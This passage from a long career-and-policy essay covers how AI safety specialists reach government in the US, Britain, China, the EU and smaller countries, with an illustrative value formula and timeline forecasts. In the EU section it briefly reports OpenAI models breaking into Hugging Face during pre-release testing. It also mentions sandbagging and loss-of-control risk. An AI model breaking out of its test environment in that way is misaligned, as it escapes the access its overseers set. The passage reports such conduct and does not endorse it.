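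All these routes work better for experts officials already trust. When Fong worked for Senator Mike Lee, he read finance bills himself but also called Senator Pat Toomey's staff, because he thought they were excellent and might have noticed something he had missed. Zelizer got access by meeting the speaker's chief of staff and offering to work for free. All 76 legislators he approached agreed to see him, a rate he doubts anyone could match in Congress. Experts usually earn this kind of trust by being useful over time, and those who appear only when a bill threatens their cause will struggle to earn it.

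### When experts disagree in public

Politicians can find a distinguished scientist on either side of most questions about AI risk. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) quotes Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects that building superintelligent AI with current methods would go catastrophically wrong. It also quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who thinks fears of an unstoppable takeover are overblown and worries more about a few companies controlling what people read. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the same line of research, so a legislator cannot decide who is right by comparing their credentials.

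Surveys help only a little. Scher told TVW that the median AI researcher in a survey by the research group AI Impacts put the chance that AI "kills us all" at about 10 per cent. In the group's 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the median was 5 or 10 per cent depending on the wording of the question, and the questions covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. Answers varied widely, most invited researchers did not reply, and expertise in building AI does not necessarily make anyone good at forecasting its effects on society.

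Officials who don't want to act can probably always find an expert who agrees with them. Disagreement among experts badly hurt SB 1047, California's AI safety bill. Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun both opposed it, so Governor Newsom could veto it without appearing to reject science. He then put Li in charge of advising him.

Experts can work around this by recommending measures that make sense whether or not the worst fears are right. Someone who shares LeCun's view of takeover risk can still accept that the public should hear about serious incidents, and the incident reports would gradually show who was right. California's group took this approach, and Li could sign its report although she had opposed Wiener's first bill. Bengio's report instead describes the disagreements, so officials can see which questions are still open. Neither approach works for a pause or a ban, because a government would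 have to give up so much that it would need to be fairly confident of the danger first.

### Experts with ties to AI companies

The first members of PCAST are the most obvious example of the problem of industry ties. The Insider's *Трамп назначил своих советников по ИИ, среди них Цукерберг, Брин и Хуанг* lists Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sergey Brin of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Larry Ellison of Oracle and the investor Marc Andreessen among the 13 people Trump appointed in March 2026 alongside the two co-chairs. Only one of the 13, the physicist John Martinis, was best known for research. If the council's membership has not changed much, the president's advisers on the dangers of frontier AI will include several people whose companies build or supply it.

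Think tanks have similar ties. In December 2026 the Special Competitive Studies Project published *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans*, the final report of a task force on AI and jobs that it ran with Nvidia. Li's start-up had funding from Andreessen's firm, which also opposed SB 1047. Georgetown's centre, by contrast, began with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, whose donors worry about catastrophic risks. None of this proves that funders bought anyone's conclusions. As with Horizon's fellows, the likelier problem is what such experts leave out.

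Excluding everyone with a connection would leave governments with little knowledge of the newest models, because most people who have trained one have worked for an AI company. Hinton spent a decade at Google. Past employment also seems less worrying than a current stake, and people sometimes speak against their own interests, as the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* appear to have done. Some sceptics doubt that even this is disinterested, arguing, according to TVW, that doomsday warnings could lead to rules favouring the technology giants over smaller competitors. That could be true of a licensing system, but it is a much less convincing explanation of why staff would ask for their own work to slow down.

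Governments can deal with most of the remaining problem by publishing advisers' interests and appointing enough people without a stake that they could write a dissent. The Warnock Committee was balanced in much this way. PCAST can have up to 24 members, so Trump has room to add independent scientists before it reports. Specialists who hope for such an appointment would be wise to sell any shares in AI companies well beforehand and keep a public list of who has paid them.

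## How do the routes differ in China, the European Union and elsewhere?

Chinese regulators depend heavily on outside experts, but often do not disclose who they consult or what interests those experts have. Scholars sometimes write part of a rule at regulators' request, much as RAND staff reportedly did for President Biden. Other American and British routes barely exist in China. Nobody can run against the ruling party on AI safety, and the national legislature almost never rejects what the leadership puts before it. In the European Union, voters elect a parliament, but normally only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law.

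### How Chinese regulators use experts

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has written most of the country's binding AI rules. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) reconstructs how the CAC made the first two, on recommendation algorithms in 2021 and on AI-generated media in 2022. Sheehan worked backwards from the finished texts to find where each term and requirement first appeared, and talked to advisers who had helped with the drafting.

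The CAC knows a lot about controlling online content but less about the technical and legal details of AI. One of its bureaus leads the drafting of each rule and may consult more than 100 experts. Most only comment, but some write clauses, occasionally as members of a formal drafting group. The bureau then sends the text to the rest of the CAC and to other ministries, publishes a draft for public comment, and circulates a revised version before issuing the final one.

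Ministry think tanks do much of the preparation for AI regulation in China. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) considered the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which belongs to the industry ministry, particularly influential. In 2019 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) directed an industry alliance, which CAICT effectively runs, to set up a committee on AI and online content. Members from companies, universities and think tanks drafted a pledge for companies to sign and technical requirements for recommendation algorithms, and collected examples of deepfake software. Officials could use the committee to learn about the technology and try out ideas before turning any of them into law.

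Scholars can also influence a rule without dealing with officials. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how delivery apps' algorithms set such tight deadlines that couriers ran red lights, and some died. The article relied on years of research by sociologists, including Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and caused a public outcry. The CAC's 2021 rules required platforms to protect the pay and rest of workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. Advisers on the drafting told Sheehan that the article was the reason for this requirement.

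During the same period, police detained leaders of couriers' strikes. An AI safety specialist in China can apparently publish alarming research, but would take a serious personal risk by organising a protest about it. Eminent people, at least, are free to warn of extinction. Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, told an official conference in Shanghai in 2024 that AI would eliminate humans if they did nothing.

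Companies also take part. In a May 2020 report, the research institute of Tencent, which owns WeChat, proposed replacing "deepfake" with the more neutral "deep synthesis". The CAC used the new term in its January 2022 draft. This may have backfired on Tencent, because the report had applied the term to AI-generated text and other harmless uses, and the CAC's rule covered those too. Sheehan could not find out whether Tencent had lobbied for the term or officials had picked it up on their own, or whether the officials had planned a broad rule anyway.

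The most important product of these rules was a register of algorithms. The legal scholar Liu Deliang had called for one in 2016, after a student died following a bogus medical treatment he had found advertised on the search engine Baidu. During the CAC's consultations, another expert pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use. The register began in 2022 as a simple filing system. After ChatGPT appeared, officials began to accept a model only once they were satisfied it was safe, so registration became close to the licensing that American senators failed to get. However, the tests mostly concerned political content. A 2023 draft standard would have required acceptable answers to more than 90 per cent of sensitive prompts, on subjects such as ideology and race.

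The American lesson that a new duty is easier to add to something that already exists does seem to hold in China, where regulators have attached later AI rules to the register.

### Three advisers and an institute

Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has some of the best-documented roles. Brookings lists him as a counsellor to the State Council, China's cabinet, and as chair of the national expert committee on AI governance. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that he chaired an advisory body to the science ministry that published ethical norms for AI in 2021, including a call to keep AI under human control. He also joined a discussion on Capitol Hill in Washington in May 2026, according to Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance*.

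Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, contributes to consultations on AI rules, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs, whose author is a close friend of hers. She also led a group of scholars who wrote a complete draft law, which Zhang and Yang offered for discussion in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*. The draft has no legal effect (The Legal 500, *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*). The State Council announced in 2023 that it would prepare an AI law, but in December 2025 Shi Jianzhong, a government adviser and vice-president of Zhang's university, was still publicly asking for progress on legislation, according to MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025). A complete draft by respected insiders has not been enough to get a law passed quickly.

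Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences works more directly on severe risks. He sits on the national AI governance committee, has warned the UN Security Council about the risk of human extinction, and runs a Beijing institute that appears to test Chinese models.

Some of these specialists got the government to back a national institute in 2025. Before the Biden administration hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, foreign contacts told the Chinese that they would need an institute of their own even to be considered for an invitation, according to Sheehan in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*. Chinese experts who cared about safety used this to argue for one. Organisations competed for the role, so the government settled on a coalition of existing bodies, the China AI Safety and Development Association.

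Singer and colleagues call this a significant victory for the specialists, but think the government mainly wanted to take part in international talks. The association does not test frontier models itself, and as of June 2025 it had not produced safety rules for Chinese developers. Later that year, two bodies under the CAC published a framework of AI risks that included loss of human control, and one of them has begun turning it into technical standards. These steps are closer to what the specialists want, although nobody outside can tell how much the specialists influenced them.

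Outsiders often cannot see who sat on a drafting group or which comments changed a text. Scholars who publicise their own roles are easier to count, so the record probably exaggerates their importance. The government has not publicly announced that the NDRC, its economic planning agency, has coordinated AI policy since ChatGPT's release. Sheehan has heard that one of the agency's vice-chairs leads a working group but cannot confirm it. The new association's website named ten experts without explaining their roles, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?*. Sheehan also warns that the Chinese officials and experts who are best at dealing with Americans often have little power at home, so fame abroad is weak evidence that someone like Xue or Zhang has changed a decision in Beijing.

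### Getting a job at the European AI Office

The European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024 to enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Its officials have legal powers that AISI's testers lack. Since 2 August 2026 they have been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, test the models, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. They sent their first formal requests on 29 August, some about safety and security, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

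The European Commission's AI Office has a small staff for this work. In June, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said it had more than 140 people, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). A month later, Stan reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people (*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). Eight think tanks have asked for 160 enforcement staff by 2030 (AI Founders, *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků*, 2026).

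The EU's AI Office planned to hire about 40 more people during 2027 if the budget allowed. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited technical specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals to apply by 8 September. The technical jobs included testing models, studying their inner workings and assessing the risk of losing control of them. Applicants had to be EU citizens, know a second EU language well enough to work in it, and register for the EU's standard recruitment test. Contracts start at one year and can last no more than six. This suits researchers who want to return to a university, but the office will keep losing people who have learned how to enforce the AI Act.

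Recruitment had already gone badly the year before. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000, which are lightly taxed but far below what frontier companies pay. Hiring took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Political pressure to balance nationalities slowed hiring further. In autumn 2025 the office still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's job had closed the previous December. Petropoulos and Reddel, in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, urged the Commission to look for the adviser outside its staff.

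At least two people left the AI Office for Britain's AISI in 2025, but the AI Office had also recruited AISI researcher Friederike Grosse-Holz and Jan Brauner from Oxford. AISI pays more and can accept nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs, but the AI Office has the power to act on what it finds.

That power still depends partly on Washington. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after American export control orders, and an unnamed official admitted that this could happen again (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, which is when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The Commission insists that it can act even at that stage if a loss of control affects the EU's market. Officials who write guidance on this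 unsettled question could decide whether the law covers some of the most dangerous incidents.

### Who wrote the code of practice

The AI Act describes the duties of general-purpose model providers in broad terms, and outside experts wrote the code of practice that explains how to fulfil them. The AI Office asked for volunteers and in September 2024 named 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs to lead four working groups. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations signed up to take part. The chairs published three drafts, took comments on each, and finished in July 2025, about two months after the legal deadline.

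Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards. Nitarshan Rajkumar, the early recruit to Britain's AI taskforce, was one of his vice-chairs. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI was a vice-chair of the group on how companies manage risk internally. These were probably the most direct drafting roles that any government has openly given to outside AI safety specialists.

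Signatories of the code must assess four severe risks from their most advanced models: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The AI Office's 2026 job advertisement asks for expertise in the same four, so the code may have affected whom the office hires. But several leading developers already had safety frameworks covering some of these risks, and the code partly describes what those companies were doing before it was written.

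The drafters also had limited freedom. Model providers got separate workshops with the chairs, and the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained that this gave industry too much say. The Commission and the member states had to approve the final code. Signing is voluntary but gives a company an easier way to show that it is obeying the law. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, while Meta had refused.

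### The scientific panel and the member states

On 1 June 2026 the European Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts for two years, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel has more formal power than most advisory committees. If its members suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, they can vote by simple majority to send the AI Office a "qualified alert". An alert lets the Commission demand documents, test the model and request safety measures. It can also lead the Commission to classify the model as posing a systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its developer.

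A third of the members can also back a request for information from a company, but according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the AI Office may refuse it. Members must publish their interests and have no conflict involving AI providers. They cannot fine anyone. Unlike PSAC, the panel must publish its opinions, except for confidential business information.

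Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The University of Cambridge reports that five people on the panel, including Ó hÉigeartaigh, are current or former members of a single Cambridge research centre. Here too, a fairly small network supplies many of the experts. It is too early to tell what the panel's experts will achieve.

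Each member state has one representative on the AI Board, a body of national officials that advises the Commission and helps coordinate enforcement. The Irish official Jean Carberry chairs it. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) describes its latest session, in November. National authorities also enforce the Act for most AI systems other than general-purpose models.

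These governments had more influence while the law was under negotiation. National governments and the European Parliament added separate rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission's 2021 proposal had lacked. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties for the developers of these models with self-regulation. They failed, but came close enough to suggest that an adviser in a French or German ministry could have had more influence that month than most people in Brussels. Legislative staff also had a say. Kai Zenner, who ran the office of the German MEP Axel Voss, took part in the technical negotiations on the Act. Legislative aides work much as they do in Congress, except that a European aide usually starts from the Commission's text.

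### Canada, Singapore and the limits of small countries

A specialist in a small government may be the only person there who understands frontier AI, so their presence could make a large difference to national policy. But that policy may hardly affect companies based in California or Beijing.

Even an expert as famous as Bengio could not get an AI law passed in Canada, his home country. He had sat on the government's advisory council on AI since 2019. In 2022 ministers introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a larger privacy bill, and in early 2024 Bengio urged a parliamentary committee to act quickly. Critics complained that the government had not consulted the public first and had left too much to later regulations. The bill died in committee in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and ended the parliamentary session.

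Canada founded an AI safety institute in November 2024, with C$50 million over five years. Like France and India, it built its institute largely from existing organisations. But Bengio has probably had more effect through the European code and the international report he chaired for Britain than through any Canadian law. Other specialists from middle-sized countries may also have their best opportunities abroad.

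In April 2025, Singapore hosted more than 100 researchers, including Americans and Chinese, to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The planning committee for the resulting document, the Singapore Consensus, included Bengio, Stuart Russell and Xue Lan. The American or Chinese government would have found it harder to host such a meeting, because the other side would have suspected its motives. The participants agreed only on what to study, and the document doesn't require developers to change anything.

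Uuk describes a more ambitious initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety. Finland and Norway lead the initiative, and 20 other countries have signed it. The EU supports it, but President Trump has dismissed existential risks from AI as a "hoax". Without the United States, such a body would have trouble inspecting most frontier companies.

Small countries have more direct power when they control something that developers need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so export officials in The Hague can affect how much computing power China gets, though American pressure strongly influenced their decisions. Most small countries have no such company, and those in the EU can probably do more through the AI Act. Ireland, with about five million people, has one seat on the AI Board, the same as Germany.

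AI safety specialists seem to have more influence within a government where they are scarce, but the evidence is a handful of cases and nobody has measured the effect. Someone who wants to influence frontier AI from a small country should look for a job connected to an international body, a supply chain or a larger market. Working on a national AI strategy is likely to have less influence.

### What non-citizens can do

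| Place | Mostly closed to non-citizens | Open to them |
|---|---|---|
| China | Civil service posts | University study and research, expert dialogues, comments on published drafts |
| European Union | Staff posts at the AI Office | Up to a fifth of the scientific panel, some code-drafting roles, public consultations |
| Canada | Elected federal office and some security posts | Federal jobs, with permanent residents on the same footing as citizens; university research |
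| Singapore | Elected office and most civil service posts | University research, international conferences |

Foreigners can have some influence in China through their ideas, and New York City's directory may be an example. Xue is also dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua, where about 80 per cent of the master's students come from outside China. Americans and Britons who want a security clearance later should keep a record of their contacts with people in China, because investigators will ask about them and may take longer to decide.

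The European panel is a better opportunity for established experts. At least 80 per cent of its members must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway or Switzerland, which leaves up to 12 places for people from other countries. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) lists Adam Gleave (United Kingdom) and Cassidy Nelson (Australia) among the first members. Bengio, a Canadian, could help write the European code, although he could not have applied for a staff job at the office that enforces it.

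Singapore's government made a research centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute in 2024. Universities there recruit internationally, so a foreign researcher has a better chance of contributing to the institute's work than of joining a ministry. In Canada, a foreign specialist with permanent residence can compete for most federal jobs without waiting for citizenship.

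## Which route is realistic for whom, and is there time?

Citizenship rules out some routes before anyone looks at an applicant's abilities, but most AI safety specialists still have several to choose from. A simple estimate can help them compare:

value = p × q × d − h

Here p is the chance of getting the role, and q is the chance that an important AI decision comes up while the person holds it and can still affect the result. The variable d is the number of percentage points the person adds to the chance of a good decision, compared with whoever would otherwise have had the job. The variable h is the harm they can expect to do, in the same units and already reduced to account for the chance that they never get the role.

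80,000 Hours argued similarly in 2019 that a specialist has to be in the right part of government at the right time, with the right expertise and the foresight to use it. Because these conditions rarely coincide, it expected the typical person in AI policy to have little effect and a few to have a very large one.

### Three people, with invented numbers

The examples here are an American machine-learning researcher with ten years' experience, a recent American graduate, and a Brazilian engineer without permanent residence in the United States or Britain. Because Brazil is not in the Commonwealth, the engineer also lacks the route into the British civil service that is open to Canadians and Indians. Every figure in the table is illustrative.

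| Person and route | p | q | d (points) | h (points) | Value (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher: temporary post in a federal agency | 15% | 40% | 3 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Researcher: informal advice to officials, keeping the current job | 50% | 40% | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Researcher: run for the House | 3% | 50% | 6 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Graduate: civil service career up to a senior post | 10% | 30% | 4 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
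| Graduate: job in a House office next year | 25% | 20% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Engineer: technical job at AISI in London | 10% | 30% | 2 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Engineer: think tank in Washington | 15% | 40% | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The researcher's agency post, for example, is worth 0.15 × 0.40 × 3 − 0.03 = 0.15 percentage points, or roughly a 1-in-670 chance of turning a bad decision into a good one. Even that small a chance may justify a year's work if the decision affects millions of people.

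The agency post beats informal advice only if the researcher would do at least 1.8 points better than the runner-up, and few applicants know who the runner-up is. They could ask who held the job before and how long it has been empty. Horizon justified a new fellowship for experienced people by pointing to a shortage of government staff who understand AI and cybersecurity, according to Ogar (2026), in *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*. If that is right, d is high for such posts, though Horizon has an interest in claiming a shortage. The House race would rank first if the researcher had a 7 per cent chance of winning. That chance seems out of reach for most researchers who have never held office, but not for a state legislator like Alex Bores.

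The graduate's ranking depends on q, the chance that an important decision will still be waiting when the graduate becomes senior. The civil service career ranks higher if q is above 15 per cent, and the House office ranks higher otherwise. The 10 per cent chance of reaching a senior post is also a guess. It comes from 80,000 Hours, which used it to suggest that 200 entrants might produce 20 senior people.

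For the engineer, p matters most, and it depends largely on immigration law. If a visa or vetting problem cut the chance of a job at AISI below 5 per cent, the Washington think tank would look better, provided it could employ a foreigner. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) offers $21,000 for a fellowship in Washington from January to April 2027, but only to people who already have the right to work in the United States, according to Opportunities for Youth (2026). GovAI can sponsor three-month visas for its British fellowship, according to its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*. Someone with a green card (US permanent residence) can apply for some jobs in Congress, though 80,000 Hours warns that these are even harder for non-citizens to get.

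The formula's inputs affect one another, although it treats them as separate. When a decision becomes important, more powerful people get interested and may take it over, as the NSA did with CAISI's tests of hacking ability. A junior official can therefore be in the right office and still have a low q.

### The odds of getting in

In 2025 Britain's civil service Fast Stream recommended 754 of 72,691 applicants for appointment, or 1.0 per cent, according to the government's *Civil Service Fast Stream* (2025). The Institute for Government calls this the lowest success rate on record. The rate was 2.2 per cent the year before, according to *Civil Service Fast Stream Recruitment Data 2024* (2024).

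The government policy scheme recommended 217 people in 2025, while 10,315 made it their first choice, so the odds were about 1 in 50. The cyber security scheme, which might appeal to technical graduates, took only 12 of 7,386. The success rate falls from 1.8 per cent for applicants aged 20 and under to 0.2 per cent for those aged 40 and over, according to Civil Service World's *Fast Stream gets biggest ever number of applicants*.

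A mid-career specialist would do better to apply for an advertised post or seek a secondment. Even then, existing civil servants have an advantage for the most senior posts. Markson (2025) reports in *Civil service appointments down by 38%* that they won 74 per cent of those the service advertised externally in 2024–25.

The American fellowships are harder to judge because their notices do not give the number of applicants. TechCongress wanted up to 20 fellows for 2026, half for each party's offices, and placed 15. Khan says in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* that the programme is now also looking for people in climate and energy, government services and science policy, so AI specialists will have to compete with them for places. According to TechCongress, 30 of the first 123 fellows became full-time congressional staff.

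Apart from the Fast Stream figure, the entries below are judgements based on the careers and studies in earlier sections.

| Route | Entry odds | Years to influence | Partisan exposure | How well gains last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career official, starting junior | About 1 in 50 for the British policy scheme; varies widely for advertised jobs | 1 to 5 for details of a rule, 10 or more for a senior post | Low in Britain, growing in the US | Well in a statute, badly in an executive order |
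| Fellowship or secondment | Low, and often for citizens only | 1 to 2 from application | Low in agencies, high in Congress | Badly, unless the person stays or a text passes |
| Testing institute | Fair for strong technical applicants | 1 to 2 | Low in Britain, high in the US | Published methods last; access to models may not |
| Legislative staff | Fair, and better just after an election | 1 to 3 | High | Very well if a bill passes, which is rare |
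| Political appointee | Very low, and only with the right party | Immediate, after years of preparation | Very high | Badly, because a successor can reverse most decisions |
| Elected member | Very low for Congress, better for a state seat | 2 to 15 | Very high | Well, though Congress can override state laws |
| Outside expert | Anyone can try, but few get a hearing | Under 1 with standing, 5 or more without | Depends on the employer | Well if officials adopt the idea |

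State governments deserve more applicants than they get. 80,000 Hours considers their jobs less competitive than federal ones, and states pass laws much faster.

### Is there time?

For many people, timing is a bigger obstacle than the chance of being selected. Horizon took applications for its 2027 fellowship until 30 August 2026 and planned to make most offers by the end of November, according to Binghamton University. Fellows usually start work the following summer. TechCongress closed applications on 25 June for a fellowship that begins in January 2027. It ends in October for early-career fellows and in December for the others, according to America's Future (2026).

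Someone who chose this path in December 2026 would have missed both programmes. If the programmes keep the same dates next year, they would start in Congress in January 2028 or with a Horizon host in summer 2028.

Some forecasters expect enormous changes before then. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their group, the AI Futures Project, had been much less sure in August, when its most bullish member put the chance of a superhuman researcher before 2029 at only 50 per cent. The biggest reason for the change was a report by the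 testing group METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, sees a 50 per cent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. By this lower bar he means an AI that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. He said AI matching the full range of human thought would take another three to six years, which leaves time for a quick career but hardly for a slow one.

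If these forecasts are right, people whom officials already know will have most of the influence in 2027. A professor who has briefed a committee's staff for years can call them the day a bill changes, while a new graduate will still be applying for jobs. Experienced people can also enter government faster. The Horizon scheme that Ogar describes took applications until 22 July 2026 and aimed to place people in executive offices as soon as possible to work on AI security. It was for US citizens, typically with two to six or more years of relevant experience, and offered $170,000 to $200,000 or more. Preference went to people with a security clearance, who could start sooner. Those without such experience may do most by working for someone who has it, for example by drafting the memo that a well-known expert takes to a senator.

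Someone who takes a fast route can still end up in the wrong office. 80,000 Hours suggests becoming someone whose advice officials seek, whichever office makes the decision. Building that reputation from scratch takes years, so in 2027 this approach will mostly help people who already have it.

The first reason to plan for a long career is that AI forecasts change so much. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. A few months later, one member, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his middle estimate for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expected human-level AI in five to ten years when he spoke in December 2025, but by October 2026 he expected it in two or three. He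 has admitted that he used some of his urgent language to make governments and others take AI more seriously, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

This gives little reason to count on another delay. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that most had predicted slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most, while company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Still, the November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. Many people who go into AI policy want such a slowdown, and if they get it, everyone else will have more time for their careers.

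Governments may also have important choices left after AI overtakes human experts. They would have to decide who may use such systems, how to check that other countries keep their agreements, and how to support people who lose their jobs. AI could draft the options, but someone with legal authority would still have to choose. This argument holds only if people stay in control. In the worst outcomes no government career has any value, so the case for a long one depends on the better outcomes.

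For the graduate, the House office becomes the better option only when the chance that the main choices about AI close within a few years passes 75 per cent. This assumes that the chance of an important decision during a senior career is 60 per cent if those choices stay open for decades and zero if they close early, with everything else fixed. Even odds between the two give the 30 per cent in the table. Early closure would probably also bring more decisions in the next few years. If that raised the House aide's q from 20 to 30 per cent, the threshold would fall to about 65 per cent.

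The top of Lifland and colleagues' range is also 65 per cent, but they were forecasting what AI can do, and governments could still have choices after that. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half. He criticises plans that need more time than 2027 allows and plans with no fallback if the crucial events come later. A graduate can meet both criticisms fairly well by taking the available job closest to a pending decision on AI. A year or two in a House office also counts as experience for a later committee or agency post, so the two routes in the table are less exclusive than the arithmetic suggests.

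### How entrants can do harm

The estimate also depends on h. If h rises from 0.03 to 0.10, the harm the researcher could expect to do in the agency post would be a little over half of the good, and the post would rate only as high as informal advice. That is plausible, because 80,000 Hours considers the risk of doing harm higher in government work than in most other AI governance jobs.

A specialist can do harm by tying AI safety to one party. Legislators in the other party can then reject a testing rule because of who proposed it, and each change of government puts existing rules at risk. With Democrats about to run Congress and a Republican in the White House, a bill that looks partisan would also be easy to veto. But nearly every job in Congress is partisan, so specialists who avoid parties give up the legislature. The usual answer is to place specialists with both parties, as TechCongress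 does by recruiting equal numbers for each. This can protect the field, although one famous candidate or donor may shape its reputation more than a dozen discreet aides do.

Specialists can also give the public false assurance, even if they never say anything untrue. A minister who employs respected researchers can say that experts have the problem under control, and people may take "the model passed our tests" to mean "the model is safe". Defenders of working inside government reply that ministers would reassure the public anyway, with no specialist there to correct them. That is a good reply if the specialist can object and can publish what the tests left out. A specialist who can do neither is probably lending the government their reputation and getting little in return.

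A harmful policy is also much harder to reverse than a misguided think-tank report is to correct, as 80,000 Hours points out. The 10^26 threshold spread from an executive order to a California law and a federal bill. If better algorithms let companies build dangerous models with less computing power, legislators will have to correct each text separately. Drafters can reduce this risk by letting an agency change the threshold or by giving the rule an expiry date, but a hostile administration could then raise the threshold, and companies could lobby to let the rule lapse. A rule can also be too strict and hold back a technology that would have done a great deal of good.

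Fear of these mistakes is a good reason to choose projects carefully, but not to leave the drafting to others, who could make the same mistakes and know less about AI. 80,000 Hours advises people to rule out actions that might do great damage, to get training and learn from others in the field, and to take on projects that match their abilities. This advice is hard to follow for people who believe the short forecasts, because training takes time they don't think they have. A newcomer is probably least likely to do harm in a job where an experienced colleague checks every draft, and most likely to do harm as the public face of a campaign.

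### Staying in research or joining a company

80,000 Hours recommended a policy job at a leading AI company over an equally senior one in Washington. It argued that companies mattered more to AI in the near term, had fewer senior people, and let staff spend more time on AI. It also expected people to move easily from a company into government later. That expectation looks weaker now that Collin Burns has lost his post at CAISI, although Jade Leung had no such trouble in Britain.

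Company policy staff also have to represent their employer. They can argue for stricter rules in private, but they can't lobby for a bill the company opposes. A company may still be the Brazilian engineer's most practical way to work on policy in Washington, because private employers can sponsor visas and most don't require citizenship.

Comparing government work with technical research is harder because the estimate leaves out what a person gives up to take a new role. Governments cannot require a test that nobody has invented, so a researcher who finds a reliable way to detect sandbagging might do more for policy than most officials. The short forecasts also weaken the case for research. Once companies prefer AI researchers to human ones, an extra human researcher will add little, while an official will still hold legal powers that no company can automate. But researchers can start on a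 useful problem right away, and getting into government usually takes months.

A researcher who is making good progress on something governments need should probably stay in research and advise officials part-time. A researcher whose work several colleagues could do equally well gives up much less by spending a year in an agency, and can usually return to research if the post achieves little.
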